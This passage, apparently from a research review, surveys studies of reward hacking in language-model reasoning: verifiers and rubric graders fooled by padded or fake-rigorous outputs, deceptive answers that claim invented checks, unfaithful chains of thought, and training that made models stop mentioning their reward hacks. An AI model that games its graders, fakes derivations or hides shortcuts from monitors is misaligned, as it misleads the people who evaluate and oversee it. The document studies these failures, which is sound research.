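Agrawal and colleagues also used both PRMs to train a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the policy scored 42.5 percent after training with the PRISM version and 31.2 percent with the original. On five harder tests, the policy trained with the PRISM version scored between 1 point lower and 6 points higher than the one trained with the original.

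Gupta and Joshi list a run in which using a PRM as the reward lowered GSM8K accuracy from 71.11 to 31.16 percent. This is probably the same run as the one with the original PRM, since the model was the same size and the final accuracy matches to the second decimal. If so, the better PRM reduced the loss but still left the policy far less accurate than it was before training.

The AIME policy may have failed because the problems were too hard for it. That can't explain the failure on GSM8K, where the policy could already solve 71 percent of the problems at the start, although it trained on a different set of problems. Gupta and Joshi also report that consulting a PRM only on problems where every attempt fails the ordinary check is safer, and they saw no hacking in that setup.

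### Accurate graders that fail in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* that a grader's accuracy on a fixed test can be a misleading guide to how it will behave in training. They studied verifiers that compare a final answer with a reference answer. These verifiers don't grade the reasoning, but if the verifier is a language model, the text it is given can still bias its verdict.

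Verifiers built from handwritten rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14 percent of the right ones, often because of format. A rule may not match "180 minutes" to "3 hours", for example. A small language model therefore rechecked every answer that the rules rejected. A policy with 7 billion parameters trained with this combination averaged 58.3 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.1 percent with the rules alone.

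The team then fine-tuned the small model to make it a better verifier. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. However, the fine-tuned verifier failed when it was used in training. After about 450 iterations the reward jumped, but independent grading by GPT-4o showed no matching improvement. The policy had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish, and its accuracy then collapsed.

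Huang and colleagues then wrote 13 kinds of deceptive answer and tested them on a range of verifiers. One kind claimed that the answer was correct and had been checked step by step. The check was invented, but this kind of answer fooled one small mathematics model 77.9 percent of the time. Verifiers that gave a verdict without writing out reasoning first were much harder to fool. Two of them accepted at most 1.1 percent of the deceptive answers in each of six representative categories.

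The researchers themselves wrote that false claim that a check had been done. The policy found cruder tricks, as other policies have. Gupta and Joshi describe one that was trained against an LLM judge until 94.26 percent of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly to empty outputs.

Tricks this crude probably don't explain the pseudo-rigor of released models, because a developer would notice a model that answers with a brace. But they suggest that pseudo-rigor should appear only when the verifier can reject rubbish and can't tell an elaborate fake from a valid solution. The Skywork PRM seems to have been a grader of this kind. A verifier that accepts an empty output gives the policy no extra reward for a fake proof.

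### Padding measured exactly

The experiments above compare rewards with the correctness of final answers, which gives little evidence about whether each written reason mattered. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can check this exactly.

The model has to explain the decisions of authorization policies, which are sets of rules that allow or block a software agent's actions. They are called "rule sets" here because "policy" can also mean a model in training. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the destination, and each feature has a few possible values. That makes 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to go through them all.

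A group of features is a sufficient reason for a decision if fixing their values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. The reason is minimal if dropping any one feature breaks the guarantee. This minimality condition is an exact version of the deletion test, which checks whether a conclusion depends on a step by removing that step.

The true score of an explanation combines two quantities. Precision P is the share of the cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason. Recall R is how much of a minimal reason the explanation covers, taking whichever minimal reason it covers best. The score is

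F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

with small penalties for a wrong decision or excessive length. Suppose the only minimal reason for blocking a request consists of three features. An explanation that cites exactly those three scores 1. If it cites them along with five others, recall is still 1, but precision is 3/8 and the score drops to 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues built seven kinds of degraded verifier, each of which gets one part of this calculation wrong. They first measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. They then trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier for 150 steps, while the exact verifier scored every output in the background. All copies started with a true score of 0.731 on four rule sets not used in training. Where the table gives two results, they come from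 runs with different random seeds.

| Verifier | How it scores an explanation | Selection error | True score after training | Features cited, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Precision and recall | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 → 3.9, 4.0 → 3.8 |
| Sufficiency | How far the cited features guarantee the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 → 7.5, 5.1 → 8.6 |
| Recall only | Recall without precision | 0.132 | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
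| Outcome only | Whether the stated decision is right | 0.504 | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
| Noisy reading | Exact formula, but misreads 15% of features as cited or uncited | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 → 4.3, 3.9 → 4.5 |
| Coarse categories | Exact formula, but confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 | 6.2 → 4.2, 4.0 → 5.4 |
| Outdated rules | Exact formula, but with one rule missing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 | 5.0 → 3.3, 4.1 → 4.5 |
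| LLM judge | Exact formula, but a language model finds the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 |

Training with the sufficiency verifier led the policy to pad its explanations. In the first run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Citing more features can never make a sufficient reason insufficient, so the policy learned to cite nearly everything. One explanation from late in training listed eight features when three determined the outcome. The explanations also used slightly fewer words, so a length limit would not have stopped the padding. The recall-only verifier also doesn't penalize extra features, and it had the same effect.

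Training against the exact verifier, by contrast, raised the true score by 0.14 on average, and the policy ended up citing fewer than four features. So grading the reasoning is not harmful in itself.

This comparison best separates the candidate causes, because the copies shared a starting point and only the verifier changed. Some of the padding predated training with the verifiers. After learning from explanations that another model had written, the copies already cited about four to six features on average. Imitation may explain that starting level, but not why the number then rose under one verifier and fell under another. Rewards for guessing don't explain it either, since the copies never had the option of declining to answer.

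A fall in the true score does not by itself show padding. The noisy verifier lowered the score about as much as the sufficiency verifier did, yet its policies ended up citing between four and five of the ten features. The noise did more than slow learning, since both runs finished below their starting score. The verifier had a 15 percent chance of misreading each feature, so it misread at least one in about 80 percent of explanations.

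The outcome-only verifier had the worst selection error, but training with it produced no padding. The model nearly always stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 training steps all its outputs earned the same reward and it learned nothing.

Training with the LLM judge did no measurable harm, with a true score of 0.865 compared with an average of 0.871 for exact training. The researchers had informally expected hacking because the judge gave higher scores than the exact verifier at the start of training. Their audit suggested otherwise, since the judge mostly ranked explanations correctly. This is reassuring about audits but is weaker evidence about LLM judges in general. The language model, Claude Haiku, only had to identify which features an explanation cited, and an exact formula then computed the score, so the model never had to decide whether an argument was sound. The result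 also comes from a single run.

Arunkumar and colleagues summarize the results in a formula for damage, meaning how far a run ends below exact training:

damage ≈ β · s · u

Here s is the selection error, and u is the share of training steps on which the outputs earned different rewards, which made learning possible. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which on average score explanations above their true value, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. Optimistic verifiers are worse because their mistakes reward a specific bad habit, while pessimistic ones mostly give good explanations too little credit. The authors fitted the formula after these runs finished, and it predicts only about half of the damage from the outcome-only verifier.

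When the team repeated the work with different software and a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, the effect went in the same direction but the constants changed. In all ten new runs with the sufficiency verifier, citations grew and the true score ended below that of exact training, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The team tested several explanations for the difference, including numerical precision and the number of parameters they trained, but none accounted for it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this kind of verifier causes padding, but it is not a reliable guide to how much harm to expect.

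The padding also carried over to real rule sets that the model had never seen, where the padded model cited nearly every feature and tied for the lowest precision of any version tested. Its F₁ score of 0.779 was still the highest, because citing everything lowers the score only slightly when most features matter to some decision. Even an exact measure can hide padding when it combines precision and recall into one number.

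These experiments covered only short explanations of rule-based decisions. The models could cite irrelevant features, but they had no opportunity to invent a theorem or a source. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, because an 8-billion-parameter model did not fit on the hardware. The incentive should still carry over to frontier models. If a grader gives credit for sufficient support and never penalizes irrelevant support, a model can always add more without lowering its score.

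### Rubrics that reward inclusion

Developers often use rubrics to train models on open-ended questions, where there is no single answer to check. A rubric lists criteria for a good response, a language model checks the response against each one, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The reward can be wrong because the grader credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters.

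Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. The weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of scientific ones. The stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92 percent of each. The panel, which took no part in the training, consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

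At regular checkpoints, the team took the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. Under the weaker grader, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on scientific ones. Under the stronger grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend.

The level of this measure is hard to interpret because verdicts that have just changed will include many of a noisy grader's random errors, even if the policy has learned nothing. The trend is more informative, especially alongside the rewards. The weaker grader's scores kept climbing while the panel's scores leveled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

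Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 criteria that graders had wrongly credited by type of mistake. In 33 percent, the criterion asked for two things and the response supplied one. In 21 percent, the response was merely on the right topic. In another 17 percent, the response made the required claim but left out the reason, contrast or qualification that should have gone with it. The two graders made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although the weaker one made about seven times as many.

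A stronger grader solved only part of the problem. The team compared the medical policy trained with that grader to the original model. The panel favored the trained policy on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubrics, but favored the original model on 78.4 percent when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

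The rubrics may explain this. About 90 percent of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format. Less than 9 percent depended on whether claims were true or on what the response should avoid. During training, responses grew longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones, which looks like padding on a larger scale.

The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the team did not train with reweighted rubrics to see whether the effect went away. Each setup had only one training run. The panel consists of language models, which may score shorter answers higher, although that wouldn't explain the loss of factual correctness. The experiments covered medicine and science, whereas a rubric for proofs can give most of its weight to validity, so graders of whole proofs may not have the same imbalance.

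The panel is expensive to run, so the team also looked for a cheaper warning sign. They had the policy write answers with the rubric provided, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This probability rises as the policy internalizes the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weaker grader's reward gave no signal to stop.

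### Which biases a policy finds

Real graders have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding one known bias at a time. An ordinary LLM judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 to the score if the response had the chosen feature. The four features tested were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself and a fixed output format.

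The experiments tested each bias on two datasets, using a 4-billion-parameter policy. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs, after 68 to 478 training steps.

How soon the policy exploited a feature depended on how often that feature already occurred in good responses. Wang, Hao and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses than in failed ones. On the instruction-following dataset, the favored words had a ratio of 1.09, and the policy was exploiting them by step 116. The policy took until step 301 to exploit the format, which had a ratio of 0.86, and until step 478 to exploit self-praise, which had a ratio of 0.53.

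This fits the leakage term in Moya and colleagues' theory, in which training that favors correct outputs can also favor hacks that resemble them. Marks of rigor are likely to have a high odds ratio, since careful solutions usually contain equations, case splits and references. A policy should therefore begin to exploit a grader's bias toward these marks early in training. This is an extrapolation, because none of the four biases was a preference for such marks, and the supposedly clean score also came from a language model.

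The model's ability to produce a feature also affects how quickly the feature spreads. Once the policy had discovered a bias, its use of the feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points over the next 100 steps. The fixed format spread more slowly. When the researchers asked the untrained model to use that format, it succeeded in only 66 percent of attempts, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features.

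### Larger models and other families

The main difficulty in applying these results to frontier models is that a more capable policy can produce more convincing fakes but can also solve more problems honestly. The few available comparisons don't show the problem shrinking as models get larger. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrongly credited new criteria again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points. In Arunkumar and colleagues' replication, giving Phi-3.5-mini more preparation before training made it more competent but raised the damage from 0.017 to 0.087.

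Differences between model families may matter as much as size. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used a model with more than 32 billion parameters. The policies in the experiments described here are also nearly all Qwen models, with Phi-3.5-mini as the exception. One study in the survey first trained six models on a set of examples, 1.2 percent of which contained reward hacking. Two Qwen models then began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while the other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, hacked little or not at all.

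Kenton and colleagues' debate experiments used a Gemini policy, which comes from a large commercial model family. But the judge ruled only on final answers, so the experiments don't show whether such a model would pad or fake its reasoning to get a better score from a grader that reads it.

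## Training on final answers, and tests of whether the written steps matter

When a grader scores a model's reasoning during training, the model can learn to pad or fake it. Models rewarded in training only for their final answers are a useful comparison, because an answer checker doesn't score the steps. If idle or invented steps are common in these models too, graders that score reasoning can't be the only cause.

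### A list in place of a rule

When a problem asks for a general statement, the final answer itself can be fake. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and lists which go east and which go west. The model has to write a short logical rule that separates the two groups.

In the simplest example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". A model can also answer "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", which repeats the examples without explaining them. A verifier that only compares the predicted directions with the known ones accepts both answers.

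Helff and colleagues tell the two apart with a method they call isomorphic perturbation testing. They rename every train and car in the puzzle, leave colors and other attributes unchanged, and check the model's answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it refers to a train 0 that no longer exists. An answer that passes the ordinary check but fails after the renaming counts as a shortcut. The method needs only the final answer, so it works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

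Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles, split equally among four levels of difficulty.

| Model | Trained by reinforcement learning on checked answers | Hardest puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumably | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Presumably | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Presumably | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumably | 8% | 0 |
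| GPT-5 nano | Presumably | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 2% | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | No | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-5 chat | Presumably not | 14% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Presumably not | 1% | 0 |

Shortcuts are less clearly specific to models trained on automatically checked answers than Helff and colleagues conclude. They had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and GPT-5 nano alone produced about three quarters of all the shortcuts. OLMo-3 32B had this training but took no shortcuts. The three Ministral models took none either, but only about half of their outputs were well-formed rules, so they had fewer chances to take a shortcut that would count.

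The two OLMo models are a better comparison because their training methods are public. OLMo-3.1 had the same kind of training as OLMo-3 but more of it, and the number of shortcuts rose from 0 to 13, which is still small.

Most of the shortcuts came on harder puzzles, and GPT-5 mini took more of them when it was set to reason for longer. Some were plain lists. Others were written as rules. In one GPT-5 answer, a train went east if it had car 0_1, or another particular car, and so on up to car 10_1. This is pseudo-rigor in the answer itself, because it puts a list in the notation of a general law. Helff and colleagues suspect that training encourages such disguises. But the ordinary check gives a plain list the same reward, so that reward doesn't favor the disguised version. The model may have been following the format the puzzle asked for.

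To test the effect of the verifier directly, the team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps. They rewarded one copy using the ordinary check and the other using the stricter check with renamed trains. The first copy's scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. Then its ordinary score kept rising while its renamed score leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. The copy trained with the stricter check never developed a gap.

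So training with a checker that examines only the answer can teach a model to fake a generalization, at least in a single pair of runs. The stricter check can also be fooled. Renaming the trains leaves their attributes unchanged, so a model could list each eastbound train's full set of colors and lengths, join the descriptions with "or", and might pass both checks without generalizing. The missing gap shows that the model wasn't listing trains by name, but not that every rule was a real generalization.

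### Cutting the reasoning short

Yu and colleagues studied the reasoning that comes before the answer. They trained small models on 40 kinds of automatically scored puzzle, such as rotating a matrix, sorting words or finding a shortest path, with a reward that depended only on the answer.

Their first measure, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), asks how much the model's answer depends on what it has written. They cut the reasoning off after its first k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability p_k that it gives its original answer. With the full reasoning of T tokens, that probability is p_T. The score averages the difference over every possible cut:

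CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives its answer a constant 90 percent probability from the first word onward, every term is zero. If that probability jumps only near the end, most terms are large.

The other measure, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), is meant to test whether a reader can work out the answer from the reasoning alone. The team deletes the answer from the reasoning and asks a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to recover it, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two replies match and 0 otherwise. Because SR measures only agreement, a clear but false derivation can score 1.

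An unfaithful text can still be a good proof, but a text that is neither faithful nor a good proof is hard to defend, because it is of little use to the model or a reader.

In the main experiment, with Qwen2.5-3B, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks during training and SR fell on 17. By the end, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1, meaning that the model's answer was mostly fixed before it wrote any reasoning. On one number puzzle, training reduced a Llama model's reasoning to the words "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions.

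Yu and colleagues trained a second set of models to answer without reasoning. On the tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the models that reasoned were about 5 percentage points less accurate than the ones that didn't. On the other tasks, reasoning raised accuracy by 18 points. The written steps therefore helped only on some tasks, even though all the tasks used the same kind of reward.

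This is good evidence that idle reasoning can arise without a grader that reads it. But this idle text looks different from the padding that a lax grader encourages. For a matrix puzzle, the model typically restated the instructions as a plan and never wrote down an intermediate matrix. In the smallest model, shorter reasoning tended to score lower on both measures. Text like this is unlikely to impress anyone. When nothing depends on the reasoning, training seems to let it deteriorate, and experiments with provers and verifiers have found a similar loss of legibility, so elaborate fakes need some further cause.

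The model's starting habits may be one such cause. Tasks that began with a high CIR or SR tended to end with one, with rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.62 respectively. This fits the imitation explanation, in which a model inherits a way of writing that training on the reward mostly doesn't change.

But CIR and SR both improved reliably on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, accuracy rose from 11 to 56 percent, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't learn to solve these problems without better intermediate reasoning.

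The paper's own example shows why higher scores aren't enough. The problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. Before training, the model described the two boundaries and stopped. After training, it found intersection points, listed a triangle's corners as (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and multiplied half the base by the height to get 4.5. The region is a square, and two of those three corners lie outside it. The square's area also happens to be 4.5, so an answer checker gives this solution full marks.

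This false derivation was produced under an outcome reward and is more persuasive than the vague text it replaced. It is only one example, and nobody has counted how many of the longer solutions contain similar errors.

### Two repairs and their limits

Yu and colleagues found two ways to make the reasoning matter again. The first was to train the small model, before reinforcement learning, to imitate step-by-step explanations from a stronger model, o3-mini, but not the final answers. They did this for eight tasks where both scores had ended near zero.

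Without this preparation, CIR ended around 0.05 and SR below 0.1. With 64 examples, CIR ended around 0.4 and SR around 0.65, and with 512 examples SR reached about 0.75. Accuracy also rose, from roughly 30 percent to between 50 and 63 percent with larger numbers of examples. Imitation is one of the suspected causes of pseudo-rigor, but it can evidently also help prevent idle reasoning when the model imitates good text.

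The second repair added CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. Rewarding either one generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its SR score by copying the question into its reasoning, so the team also computed a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the scores still improved.

Neither reward requires the steps to be true. In one task, the model has to find how many swaps turn a string of ones and zeros into an alternating one. Before answering, a model trained with the CIR reward wrote that it had filled in two lists, and it printed about twenty numbers for each, such as 992, 210 and 689. It concluded that the string needed 557 swaps. A string of about twenty digits never needs more than ten. The numbers look like the output of a standard algorithm, but no such calculation could have produced them.

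The quality measures not used in training wouldn't have detected the invented lists. The team had GPT-4o-mini check whether solutions contained concrete steps and explicit calculations, and the lists count as an improvement on that check. The CIR reward is higher for text that affects the answer, and invented numbers can affect it as well as real ones.

Training on the written reasoning can also hide shortcuts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, which describes a small experimental run with such training. In that run, the training cut hacking-related terms by 61 percent, while the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

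### Right answers without a derivation

The models in these training experiments are small. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) audits solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry to see how often stronger models reach a correct answer without deriving it. The paper calls this solution hacking, where a guess, a search, a memory or a bare assertion replaces the step that the problem was meant to test.

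Twenty-one experts with PhDs labeled 300 solutions by three leading models, with one expert per solution. They judged 35.2 percent to be hacks, but the team had deliberately included many suspicious solutions. The team used these labels to help design and test an automatic panel of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The panel then audited 3,528 solutions by eleven models. Its input did not include the correct answers or whether a solution had reached them, and no model judged its own work.

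The share of correct answers that the panel flagged ranged from 8.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1 percent for GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference. It was 21.0 percent for GPT-5.5 and 23.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Hacks were more common on harder problems. For the strongest version in each model family, the panel flagged 2.2 percent of all solutions to easy problems, 16.1 percent on competition problems and 26.3 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions.

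Some of the hacks are clearly guesses presented as derivations. In one problem, the model had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It got stuck on the forces, wrote "let's recall known fact", gave a parabola from memory and added a two-line justification. In another solution, the model stated a formula for the longest tour through equally spaced points on a circle, described it as known, and checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points before applying it to 1,038.

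In the most striking example, a model invented a check, reporting that it had tested a number exhaustively and found it to be prime. The number is 23² × 1867. The expert found the error by doing the arithmetic, but the team's automatic auditor at the time accepted the report.

Guessed formulas and guessed answers made up 66 to 80 percent of the hacks by the four models for which the team gives a breakdown. Not all of these solutions were pseudo-rigorous, because some models guessed openly and so gave the reader no false confidence. One wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before trying a candidate.

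Some flagged solutions even prove their answers correct. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for six consecutive primes that multiply to it. The model took the sixth root, searched nearby for primes and found six with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the search replaced the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so checking the product proves the answer is correct. The study measures whether a solution used the intended skill, which is a stricter standard than whether the argument supports its conclusion.

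The panel's own errors add more uncertainty. It agreed with the experts on 75.4 percent of solutions, missing 39 percent of the hacks they had confirmed and flagging 17 percent of the solutions they considered clean. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel missed more hacks than it wrongly flagged. That depends on how common hacks are. If both error rates were the same everywhere, the panel would exaggerate the problem whenever the true share was below about 30 percent:

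0.17 / (0.17 + 0.39) ≈ 0.30

The error rates clearly vary, since the panel flagged only 2.2 percent of solutions on easy problems. A separate correction, based on how often experts disagreed with an earlier automatic auditor, raised the estimates for the three strongest models in all three subjects. So the estimates may well be too low, but the panel's tendency to miss hacks doesn't prove that.

A grader that looks for wrong steps is a poor substitute for this kind of audit. When the team tried one on 226 correct solutions, it passed 14.7 percent of the hacked ones and flagged 53.0 percent of the honest ones, often for small slips. A hacked solution can pass because a guess followed by a correct check may contain no wrong step.

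### Guessing when "I can't solve this" is an option

Ren and colleagues also tried to discourage hacks with instructions, without retraining. In the strictest version, they told the model to name its method in advance, mark each key step as derived or guessed, and write "CANNOT SOLVE RIGOROUSLY" if any key step was a guess.

Averaged over the three panel models, the share of hacked solutions on hard problems fell from 22.3 to 6.9 percent. Accuracy fell from 41.5 to 33.3 percent, but the share of answers that were both correct and free of hacks fell only from 34.7 to 31.3 percent, so most of the lost accuracy came from answers the models hadn't properly derived. The models declined to answer 22.5 percent of the time, whereas they never declined under the ordinary instructions.

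This fits the explanation based on rewards for guessing, as does the increase in hacks on harder problems. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of abstention, because the instructions also prohibited shortcuts. The new instructions could also have made some hacks harder for the panel to spot instead of preventing them.

Ren and colleagues conjecture that models learned to guess because their training rewarded only the final answer. They did not run a training experiment to test this, but say that one should follow.

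Their comparison of model versions gives the conjecture mixed support. The share of hacked solutions fell from 49.5 to 37.0 percent between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7 to 13.4 percent between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3 percent in version 4.5 to 20.4 percent in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2 percent in version 4.8. If newer versions had more training on checked answers, the conjecture alone would imply a steady rise. But newer models can also solve more problems properly, and the two effects can't be separated without details of their training.

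### Evidence from inside the model

An auditor can show that a calculation is wrong or missing from the written steps, but not whether the model did it internally. To look for such internal calculations, researchers at Anthropic have developed tools that identify features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts) and trace how they influence each other and the output.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes several examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for an intermediate step, the square root of 64, so the written steps matched the model's internal computation. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers' tools showed no evidence of one.

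In another version of the cosine problem, the user offered a wrong answer as a hint, and the model worked backward from it but wrote the steps as if it had calculated the answer from them. The hint was 4 and the next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model wrote that the cosine of 23,423 was 0.8. The real value, in radians, is about 0.755. When the researchers changed the hint, the model changed its written steps to reach the new answer.

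These are single examples that the researchers picked because their tools worked well on them. Even on short prompts, the tools capture only a fraction of the model's computation, so a calculation could have happened in the part they miss. The examples show that a model can write out a calculation it apparently never did, but they can't show how often this happens or what kind of training leads to it.

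A simpler example from the same work gives some support to imitation as a cause. Claude added 36 and 59 using two parallel processes, one that estimated the sum and one that worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from human explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it. If so, training on human text is enough to make a model's explanation differ from its calculation, even if no grader rewards the difference.

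Other researchers have tested faithfulness on more than a few prompts. *Reasoning for No Reason*, a news summary, describes an experiment in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints swayed the models' answers, but the models often didn't mention them in their reasoning. This method doesn't require access to a model's internals, but it detects only influences that the researchers planted.

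*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and reports that models trained to follow instructions often settle on an answer before writing any reasoning. This agrees with what Yu and colleagues found by cutting reasoning short, and suggests that the circuit-tracing examples weren't peculiar to one model.

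Even a model that has only learned to predict text can use its written reasoning to reach an answer. Chen, Plaat and van Stein studied two Pythia models, which were trained without reinforcement learning. They recorded features that were active while a model reasoned through grade-school math problems, then inserted them into a run in which the model answered directly. This significantly raised the probability of the answer in the model with 2.8 billion parameters, but had no reliable effect in the one with 70 million. Whether a model trained only by imitation uses its written reasoning may therefore depend partly on its size.

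## Experiments and a case report on human readers

People read what models write, and developers train many models on human ratings. If raters give higher scores to work that looks careful, a reward model trained to predict those scores will learn to do the same.

### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science and came to suspect that researchers there were too impressed by equations. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested this with 200 American adults recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All reported having a postgraduate degree, usually a master's. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing among foragers and one on how a criminal record affects job seekers, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

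Eriksson chose one of the two abstracts at random and added a sentence that gave an equation for a mathematical model of "sequential effects". The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract, so the addition was purely idle.

| Area of degree | Participants | Average rating advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
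| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall advantage of 4.7 points is statistically reliable but small compared with the differences between individuals, which had a standard deviation of 21 points. Eriksson counts medicine among the fields that didn't show the effect, but the 16 people in that field are too few to tell. The effect was at least as strong in people who had read over 100 research reports as in those who had read 10 to 100.

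Mathematical training may explain why the first group was not impressed, but Eriksson did not test this, and the groups probably differed in other ways. He points to a similar result from 2008, when Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological phenomena. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience, while neuroscientists did not. Eriksson's participants rated the quality of the research, not whether they believed its conclusion, and they earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work.

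Even a small bias like this could matter in training. If the rating differences roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant would prefer the abstract with the equation about 59 percent of the time. Many reward models turn such preferences into scores whose difference is the logarithm of the odds, here ln(0.59/0.41) ≈ 0.36. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, as in the earlier worked example, the best possible policy would have its odds of including the equation multiplied by

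exp(0.36/0.05) ≈ 1,300

This extrapolates from abstracts to model outputs and assumes that the equation affects nothing else in the score. Raters with backgrounds like those in Eriksson's first group would give the policy no such incentive.

### Training for human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model trains on rewards modeled on human judgment. They used two models with 7 billion parameters, both now several generations old.

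One model answered questions about passages that averaged roughly 5,000 tokens. It had to choose between two answers and write an argument for its choice. The team trained it in two runs, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two chatbots.

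The other model wrote programs and was rewarded when a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The team chose this rule because people in a pilot study had judged programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The rule's results correlated with people's judgments at 0.59, slightly below the correlation between two people's judgments (0.63).

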